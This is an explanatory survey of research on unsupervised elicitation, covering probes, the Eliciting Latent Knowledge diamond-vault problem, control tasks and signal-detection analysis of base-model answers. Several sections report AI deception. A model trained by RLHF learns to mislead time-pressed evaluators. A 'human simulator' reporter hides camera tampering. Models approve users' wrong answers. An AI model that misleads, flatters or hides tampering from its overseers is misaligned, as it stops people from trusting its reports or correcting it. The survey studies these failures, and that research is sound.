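# Unsupervised elicitation: drawing out concepts a pretrained language model already has

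## Why look for knowledge without labels

Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get a language model to apply a concept it has already learned, such as the difference between a true claim and a false one, without showing it any examples that someone has marked true or false. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model (or pretrained model), which nobody has yet trained to follow instructions or to please users. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones will predict a textbook or a forum thread better than one that can't, so a base model may learn such distinctions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and hold that pretrained models already have rich representations of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness,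 and that later training mostly needs to draw these out. This is a hypothesis, and much of the research in this area tests how far it is true.

### One maths problem

GSM8K is a collection of school math word problems that researchers in this field often use. In one of them, Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and gives eight to each of five friends. How many pencils were in each box? One proposed solution multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, adds the ten Arnel kept, and divides 50 by 10 to get 5. A careless solution might leave out the ten he kept and arrive at 4. The model's task is to judge whether a proposed solution is correct rather than to solve the problem.

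An example's label is the answer attached to it, so the solution that reaches 5 is labeled "true" and the one that reaches 4 is labeled "false". Golden labels are the ones a benchmark treats as correct. Even these take some work to produce. For GSM8K, Wen, Ankner and colleagues checked the final answer and also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the intermediate steps with the reference solution.

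The easiest way to get a verdict from a base model is to prompt it, which means giving it a text to continue. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that states the problem and the proposed solution and ends with "I think this claim is". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the solution's score is the log-probability of a positive word minus that of a negative word. The prompt can be zero-shot, with no worked examples, or few-shot, with a few already judged solutions placed first.

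A researcher can also look inside. While the network processes the prompt it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These are its activations, or hidden states, and they may carry information that never reaches the output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. If *h* is the list of activations at the end of the solution, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that *p* can stand for the probability that the solution is correct. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe. For each question, take one correct and one incorrect answer, record the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), fit a separate probe for each layer, and keep the layer whose probe does best on questions set aside for the purpose. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random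 correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small probes, many of them linear, to predict whether an answer was correct. They tested six reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on a different set of maths problems and 0.56 on logic questions. None of the six were base models, and the method did much worse on an ordinary chat model from the same family, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone puts the information there. The probes also needed labels, whereas contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, fits a probe without any.

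In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects labeled solutions from an outside source and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the labels. (Internal coherence maximization, the method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues, replaces the outside labels with ones that the model generates.) For open-ended output, such as a chatbot's answers, developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to rate or compare answers, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then use reinforcement learning to push another model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model for Arnel's pencils would score each written solution, and any flaw in the human ratings would pass into its scores.

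### Where human labels go wrong

Anyone can label the pencil problem in a minute, but even experts can't reliably check the answers to some tasks. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close reading of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark of expert questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or not physical.

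Most training labels come from people who have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The evaluators also had a model's argument for one answer to read. They were wrong a little over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten students with ten minutes per program misjudged 31% of programs. On some tasks, the model is better than the people who would label its training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time, while a language model could reach 80%.

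*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) separates scattered labelling errors from systematic ones. Scattered errors may do little harm, because a network that already has the right concept can find it simpler to fit that concept than to fit the noise. Systematic errors form a pattern that is easy to learn. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, a model can score well by agreeing with the rater. Harris and colleagues gave a chat model with 7 billion parameters one-digit addition problems along with a user's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Before any further training, the model was right 52.6% of the time and its rate of approving wrong answers was 47.4%, which is hard to explain by ignorance of addition.

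More worryingly, training on human approval may teach a model to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect. After RLHF, their evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, depending on the setting, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points on reading questions and 18 on programs.

Those figures are weak evidence. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88% of the examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and that the reward model never received the passage at all. When they supplied the full text and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from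 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment measured it.

The corrected result is encouraging for human feedback when the judge has the facts. The broken version accidentally approximates a judge who lacks them, because a reward model without access to the story can only reward arguments that sound right. People who want to avoid human labels expect human judges to be in that position more often as models take on work that their supervisors can't follow.

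### The diamond and the camera

The standard statement of the problem predates these experiments and comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many moving parts that its owner doesn't know how to operate. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos and carries them out.

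Some of those actions will stop burglars. Others might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on an empty pedestal. The owner can't tell these cases apart on the screen. But the predictor correctly predicts the video, and it could hardly predict that the camera in a robbed vault will still show a diamond unless something in its computation reflected the tampering. This is the latent knowledge in the title, and the problem is how to extract it.

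An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Its training data would come from scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. The hope is that it goes on answering honestly in scenes that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that this training could produce:

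- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both report that the diamond is there when nothing has happened, and both report tampering when it is clumsy. They agree on every training example, so they get the same training score. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is the one case the owner needed a reporter for. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a higher training score, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't.

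Better labels don't obviously help. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the scene truthfully. These labels penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a very thorough observer who checks every trick a human operator could have thought of. AI assistants could improve people's understanding before they label anything, but then the bad reporter imitates the best-informed human and still misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands. In the hardest case, nothing in the predictor's model of the world corresponds to "diamond". The centre's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, names this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

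Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. They say it isn't obvious whether ordinary training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator, and they find it plausible on its face that direct translation is more natural for a network to learn. Harris and colleagues argue that the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs is real, and point to studies in which hidden states predict whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. These studies support the idea that there is something to elicit, but they don't show which reporter a given training method would produce.

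The same distinction applies to the maths problem. A model trained on human verdicts could learn to predict either whether a solution is correct or whether a human checker would accept it. These predictions would be the same for Arnel's pencils but may differ for a forty-page proof.

One response is easy-to-hard generalization, which keeps human labels but uses them only where they are reliable, training on easy tasks in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The example of the two reporters was meant to question essentially this approach. Unsupervised elicitation drops the labels altogether. With no human verdicts in the training data, a model gets no direct reward for copying human mistakes, but it also loses information about which distinction people cared about. Canavan and colleagues point out that human beliefs, political leaning or sentiment may be more salient to a model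 than truth, and any of these could divide a set of statements neatly in two. Training without labels could therefore still produce a human simulator, if the model picks out what people believe instead of what is true.

### Truth, correctness and preference

Most of the experiments concern one of three concepts, and the case for doing without human labels isn't equally strong for all of them.

The usual test for truth is TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. One question is which cities get less rainfall than Boston, and the model has to judge the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. Whether that claim is true depends on measured rainfall, not on what people believe. Because the questions concern popular errors, true answers are likely to differ from typical human answers.

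A solution is correct, in the sense of the pencil problem, if it follows from the question, which we can check with arithmetic. A solution can reach the right number through a wrong step, so a careful set of labels has to cover the working as well as the answer.

Preferences are different because they can't be checked against anything but human opinion. Alpaca, a set of user requests with two responses each, includes a request for a medium-level sudoku. One response says that a puzzle is attached, and the other explains that a sudoku has 81 squares and where to start filling them in. The model has to judge which is "more helpful and harmless". Wen, Ankner and colleagues used the majority vote of four people as the golden label. They report that their method beats training on human labels here, meaning that it agrees with that vote more often than a model trained on one person's label per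 example does. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that on subjective or value-laden tasks, the "true" label may differ between annotators.

A person who labels a false claim as true has made a factual mistake that a model could in principle avoid. A person who labels the worse sudoku response as better may have been hasty or may not have noticed that no puzzle was attached, and a model could avoid that mistake too. But if people disagree because they want different things, there's no further fact for the model to have learned. Even without labels, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write in the blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their method needs people to supply something like a task description or a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. In the Alpaca experiment, for example, people chose the words "helpful and harmless".

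## What counts as already knowing a concept

The claim that a base model "already knows" which solutions are correct can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one of them may leave the others open. If C is the concept, such as the correctness of a proposed solution to the pencil problem, then people who say that a model knows C may mean that:

- a probe can read C from the model's activations;
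- the model uses C when it computes its output;
- the model's outputs express C, so that someone who saw only the answers could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones;
- a small hint, such as a reworded question or a few worked examples, gets the model to apply C to new cases.

### How the senses come apart

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to a chat model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a flipped negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a linear probe on its activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument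 that weren't in the probe's training data. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's own accuracy from 50% to about 81%.

A model can also use a concept without expressing it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. A model that reliably gives wrong answers on request has to work out the right ones to avoid them.

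In other cases a model could express a concept without using it. Many of the invalid conclusions in the logic experiment sounded odd on their own. Villuri and colleagues fitted a probe without the premises, and it still scored 0.93 on the negated conclusions. A model that judged only plausibility would therefore get most of those items right without checking whether the conclusions followed from the premises. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, where the probe scored 0.92 with them and 0.59 without them.

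Activation patching tests whether a network uses certain activations by copying them from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies it to an image model that counts black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the parts of the image that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same places, yet copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. A probe's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether the model uses the activations being probed. The model was small and the task artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

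Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for a similar divergence in a 9-billion-parameter chat model told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a truth probe and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of simpler features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.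 The probe's features therefore had some effect on the answers, but their weights in the probe were a poor guide to which ones mattered.

A hint might also work when a probe finds almost nothing. In another task from the logic study, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, and the probe scored only 0.58. A model might still solve such a problem if prompted to write out each position, because writing the steps would add computation that a single pass through the network doesn't perform.

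### What a successful probe shows

A probe's success is hard to interpret because the probe itself learns from labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In that case, the probe has learned the concept from the labels, using the activations as little more than a copy of the text.

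Their remedy is the control task. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where every word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control version, each distinct word gets a tag at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Nothing in ordinary text could have taught a language model this assignment, and a probe that reproduces it must have memorized it. They define

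selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and prefer probes for which the difference is large. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, they got these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

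The probes score almost the same on the real task. The random tags show that the large probe could have got most of its score by memorizing, and that even a linear probe can memorize a lot. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

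*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't help a probe predict random tags. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Transmitting the labels takes few bits if the activations represent the property clearly.

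Truth probes need a somewhat different control. Words recur across sentences, but each solution to the pencil problem appears only once, so memorizing random verdicts would not help a probe judge new solutions. The greater danger is that a probe learns a shortcut that also works on new examples. In the logic experiment, a simple measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion reached an AUROC of 0.76 without access to the model. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten surface features of the answer, including length and format, predicted correctness as well as the probes did or better. A truth probe has to beat baselines like these before its score is much evidence about the model.

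### Standards for belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, but they leave open whether current models do. They propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

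*Accuracy* means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This criterion is too weak because researchers can only test it on settled questions, where true statements are also "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online". A probe that tracks one of those properties instead of truth can also pass. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained for accuracy in 2023 using statements without negations. On common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the test cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.

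*Coherence* means that a claim and its negation get opposite readings, that paraphrases get the same reading, and that the reading of "A and B" fits those of A and B. People can check this without labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but "it is even" and "it is odd" should still get opposite readings. Contrast-consistent search is based on this idea. But properties other than truth can pass the same test, and one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is being believed by most Westerners.

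*Uniformity* requires one way of reading the activations to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted to claims about cities also works for claims about numbers. A 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provides some weak evidence against it, because the direction that separated true from false seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

*Use* requires the representation to guide the model's behaviour as beliefs do. Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the representation marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence of use. A full test would require understanding how the model produces its outputs better than anyone now does.

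People can measure accuracy only on questions for which they have the answers, but they want to use unsupervised elicitation on questions for which they don't. Extending accuracy results to those questions relies on uniformity, the condition for which the evidence looks doubtful. The accuracy condition also suits truth better than preference, because the only check on preference is human opinion.

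### Whether a model must represent correctness

A more basic objection, from Kazei (2026) in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, is that a model may not encode whether its answer is correct. Correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and the same process inside the model can produce both right and wrong answers. Refusing to answer, by contrast, is a decision the model makes, so something in the network must encode it.

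Kazei put 784 factual questions to a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared probes of its activations with classifiers given only features such as the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Its lead in predicting whether the model would be correct was 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

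Llama 3.2 3B, another small chat model, gave a very different result. On two other question sets its correctness probe led by 25 and 21 points, and most of the lead remained after Kazei removed the refusals. So some models seem to represent something close to correctness, though a model needn't. Kazei favours the explanation that Llama 3's developers added a training stage that taught the model to refuse questions it was getting confidently wrong. The experiment can't separate this from other differences between the model families. If the explanation is right, the signal comes partly from later training, and a base model might lack it.

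A "correctness" probe may measure what the model believes rather than what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the models' own answers. The probes' readings helped predict whether a model would retract an answer, but they did not always match whether the answer was right. Such a probe would not distinguish a fact from a misconception that the model has thoroughly absorbed.

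This objection is stronger for facts such as Boston's rainfall, which the model may have learned incorrectly, than for the pencil problem, where the question contains everything the model needs to check an answer.

### What "never taught" leaves out

A base model is given no labels for the task, but its training text may still have taught it the concept. That text contains many examples of people judging claims, such as forum corrections, marked homework, reviews of arguments and fact-checks. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when a model improves without outside feedback, the supervision is already in the pretrained model's prior, meaning its expectations about which texts are likely. They describe the search for better answers as unsupervised and the whole pipeline, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

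A base model trained on web text may even have seen GSM8K's questions and answers, which are public. Chat models have also been trained with human feedback, which is a reason for caution about the probing results on language models above. Villuri and colleagues also tested the base version of their smallest model. It too answered YES almost every time, but the gap between its scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.91, so pretraining was apparently enough for that model to distinguish them.

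If a model learned "true" from human verdicts in text, it may have learned what people call true rather than what is true. The human simulator from the diamond problem could therefore arise in pretraining, before anyone chooses an elicitation method. Qiu and colleagues' theory suggests a related limit. It predicts that a model can improve itself when its prior approximates whatever generates the right answers well, and that condition is least certain to hold for questions beyond anything people have written about.

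### What people still supply

A method without task labels still gets information from the people who run it.

Researchers write the question used to test whether a model knows a concept. In one of Villuri and colleagues' tests, a model with 4 billion parameters had to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the model nearly always scored conclusions that didn't follow above those that did, giving an AUROC of 0.03.

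Researchers also supply information when they choose the examples. If a question set mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended, "correct" and "old" are nearly the same label. Kazei added obscure questions about the past so that the two labels would differ more often. The proportion of true items also carries information. Villuri and colleagues knew that half of the conclusions were valid, so for the model that always answered YES, they moved the cut-off between YES and NO until half of the answers fell on each side. This alone raised accuracy to 81%, as high as with a cut-off fitted to labels.

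Researchers choose the consistency rule, for example that a claim and its negation must get opposite verdicts. Any labelling that obeys this rule still obeys it after someone swaps "true" and "false" throughout, so the rule can't determine which group is true. Researchers look at some answers to decide that, and they usually report success by comparing the result with golden labels. If they also use those labels to pick the best prompt or layer, the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

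### Pointing at a concept and teaching it

These inputs can decide the outcome even when they are tiny. If each of 1,000 items needs a yes or a no, there are 2^1000 possible labellings, or about 10^301. Specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,000 bits, so teaching a model a labelling with no pattern would require supplying all 1,000 labels.

Now suppose that pretraining has left the model with only 16 plausible concepts for sorting these items, such as true against false or cheerful against gloomy. Suppose also that the 16 are equally likely and that each splits the items evenly and independently of the others. One label then rules out about half of the candidates:

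16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Picking out one concept from 16 takes about four labels (log₂ 16 = 4 bits), and the concept then determines the other 996 labels. Four labels are enough if the items are well chosen. If the items are drawn at random, four labels leave about one wrong candidate on average, and it takes eight to be roughly 94% sure that only the right one remains.

A single example is sometimes enough to identify the intended concept, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls hypothesis collapse. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example may show which. One yes-or-no label could identify the right concept among the 16 only if that concept gives one answer for the item and the other 15 give the opposite. Such a label carries at most one bit on average over the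 possible answers. *Bits That Count* reports that, in real models, a few bits can unlock much of an ability they already have, while teaching a new one to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more.

The 16 concepts don't have to be equally likely. Identifying a concept with a prior probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits instead of four, which is still far below 1,000. It matters more that the concepts are independent. If "true" and "what most people believe" agree on 95% of the items, a random label separates them only one time in 20, so it takes 20 labels on average to tell them apart. If they agree on every item that people can label, as the direct translator and the human simulator do, no number of labels can distinguish them. And if the intended concept isn't among the 16, someone has to teach it to the model.

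### A working criterion

This suggests a definition based on what a hint can achieve. *A base model already knows a concept, for a given kind of example, to the extent that information far too slight to teach the concept gets the model to apply it to new examples.* Several checks make the definition usable:

- Count everything that comes from outside: labels, the wording of the question, known proportions, and any choice someone made after looking at golden labels.
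- Try the same kind of hint with an arbitrary labelling, in the spirit of a control task. If the model extends that to new examples just as well, the hint hasn't shown prior knowledge of the concept.
- Include new examples on which the concept and its closest rivals disagree, such as true claims that most people reject.
- Compare the result with what a classifier could do from the surface of the text.

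A probe's success is a reason to look for such a hint, and evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads is a stronger reason. The small logic model does fairly well by this standard. After four worked examples, it judged new forms of argument with 81% accuracy, well above its starting point. But the strongest evidence that it was tracking validity rather than plausibility came from the probe rather than its prompted answers. A hint's failure is weaker evidence than a success, because another hint might have worked.

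## Measuring what the model's outputs already show

A model that answers YES to every question may still give YES a higher probability when YES is the right answer. Anyone who can read the output probabilities can check this without a probe. This check is a sensible first step, because a probe that seems to find hidden knowledge may only be recovering information already in those probabilities.

### The margin and its threshold

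For a yes-or-no question, the margin compares the probabilities of the two answers:

m = log P(YES) − log P(NO)

A model that has to choose between the two words chooses YES when *m* is above zero, so zero is its threshold.

Suppose a model reads four proposed solutions to the pencil problem. The two correct solutions get margins of 5.1 and 4.6, and the two incorrect ones get 3.8 and 3.1. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. But both correct solutions score above both incorrect ones, so the ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. With a threshold of 4.2 instead of zero, every answer would be right.

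Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates ranking from answering. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates positive cases from negative ones, and the criterion is how much evidence an observer needs before saying yes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies this theory to language models and notes that poor sensitivity requires better training data or a better model design, whereas recalibration is enough to fix a badly placed criterion.

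If H is the share of positive cases that get a YES and F is the share of negative cases that get one, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to say YES. If a model always says YES, H and F both equal 1 and z is infinite, so its answers give no usable value for d′. Only something finer than the answers, such as the margin, can show whether it ranks the cases well.

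Two models with similar accuracy can have opposite biases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two chat models on a test of when to call an outside tool. The models' balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. On a separate test of whether using a tool made sense, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could determine said YES less often than they should have. When the researchers reversed the question, they found that in a few models this was largely a preference for the word "No". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports strong biases towards yes in some models and towards no in others.

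A higher AUROC doesn't prove that a model knows more, because ranking can improve even while the answers get worse. Cacioli had a base model answer trivia questions at several temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Between the lowest and the highest temperature, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, but the probabilities that the model gave its own answers became better at separating right ones from wrong ones.

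### A verdict lost at the threshold

The small chat model answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, but its margin had an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations that reached 0.964, so most of what the probe could detect was also present in the probabilities of the model's two answer words. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

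The problems came from 30 forms of argument. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 forms, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form in turn. The threshold was about 2.93 every time, and changing it alone eliminated most of the errors, raising accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Why 81%, and not more? Suppose that half of the items are valid, and that the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width whose peaks are d′ standard deviations apart. Then

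AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

best possible accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of 1.72 for this model, which predicts an AUROC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of about 80.5%. Both are close to what they observed. A better threshold would hardly have helped, and reaching the probe's accuracy of 90% would take a better ranking.

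The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models, which gave 90 combinations with naturally meaningful answer words. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset passed about two standard deviations, accuracy was near chance however well the margin ranked the items. A threshold fitted for one prompt may therefore work poorly for another. In transfers between phrasings, accuracy was 77 to 83% when the offsets were similar and 63 to 75% when they differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the bias from a prompt with a placeholder instead of the problem, a well-known shortcut, raised accuracy only to 55.9%.

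The offset also explains most of the effect of worked examples. Adding four of them to the prompt moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01. The AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, and the order of the items stayed largely the same. Here the examples mostly helped the model place its threshold, which suggests that even examples with random labels might help. Long written reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90%. No threshold could have achieved that, so the written steps probably added computation.

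For larger models from the same family, there was much less to repair:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

When the models could answer freely, the largest did worse than the middle one because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO, not because it judged the arguments less well. A benchmark that counts such answers as errors measures both what the model knows and how well it follows the format.

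The small model's tendency to agree was present before it was trained on human preferences, since its base version had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had an average margin close to zero and answered 91.4% of the problems correctly. Unsupervised elicitation often starts from base models, and a small one may appear to lack knowledge only because its threshold is in the wrong place.

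### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe can suggest why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to the activations |
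| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither of these |

The small logic model fell between the categories. It was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin was too large to be noise, so part of the verdict was also concealed. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the lead was 0.010 and 0.008, barely distinguishable from zero. The reversed ranking when the letters "A" and "B" stood for the verdicts fits none of these categories, because a new threshold can't fix it.

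To check that the method didn't find hidden knowledge everywhere, Villuri and colleagues also needed a task on which it should find none. They used the ant-on-a-grid task, in which the model judges whether an ant's stated final position is right. Every false position was the true final position of some other ant, so the coordinates alone didn't reveal whether the stated position was right. A probe that saw only the coordinates scored exactly 0.500.

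The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is close to a diagnosis of "absent". On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the model seemed to have computed part of the answer without using it in its output. The margin of a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.80, and a new threshold raised the model's accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. The method gave different diagnoses for different tasks and models, as it should. However, "absent" means only that the researchers found nothing with a linear probe in the places they looked, and both the logic problems and the mazes are artificial.

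### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

The case for hidden knowledge looks stronger for facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows a fact by how it ranks possible answers. They take every pair made up of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all such pairs

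The score can come from the output probabilities or from the activations, and knowledge is hidden to the extent that K is higher for the activations than for the output probabilities. Unlike an ordinary AUROC, K compares only answers to the same question, so a score can't get a high K just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

The study tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. It used three output scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked to judge the answer. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on labelled answers to other questions.

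One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, so there were eight correct-incorrect pairs. One model had a strong tendency to answer "BMW", so its probability of producing each answer ranked only three pairs correctly. Its "True" score ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. But the probe's highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer, including the correct ones.

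The probe had the highest average K for all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score. For example, if the output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with this lead would rank 70% correctly. The gap depended heavily on the model, at 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

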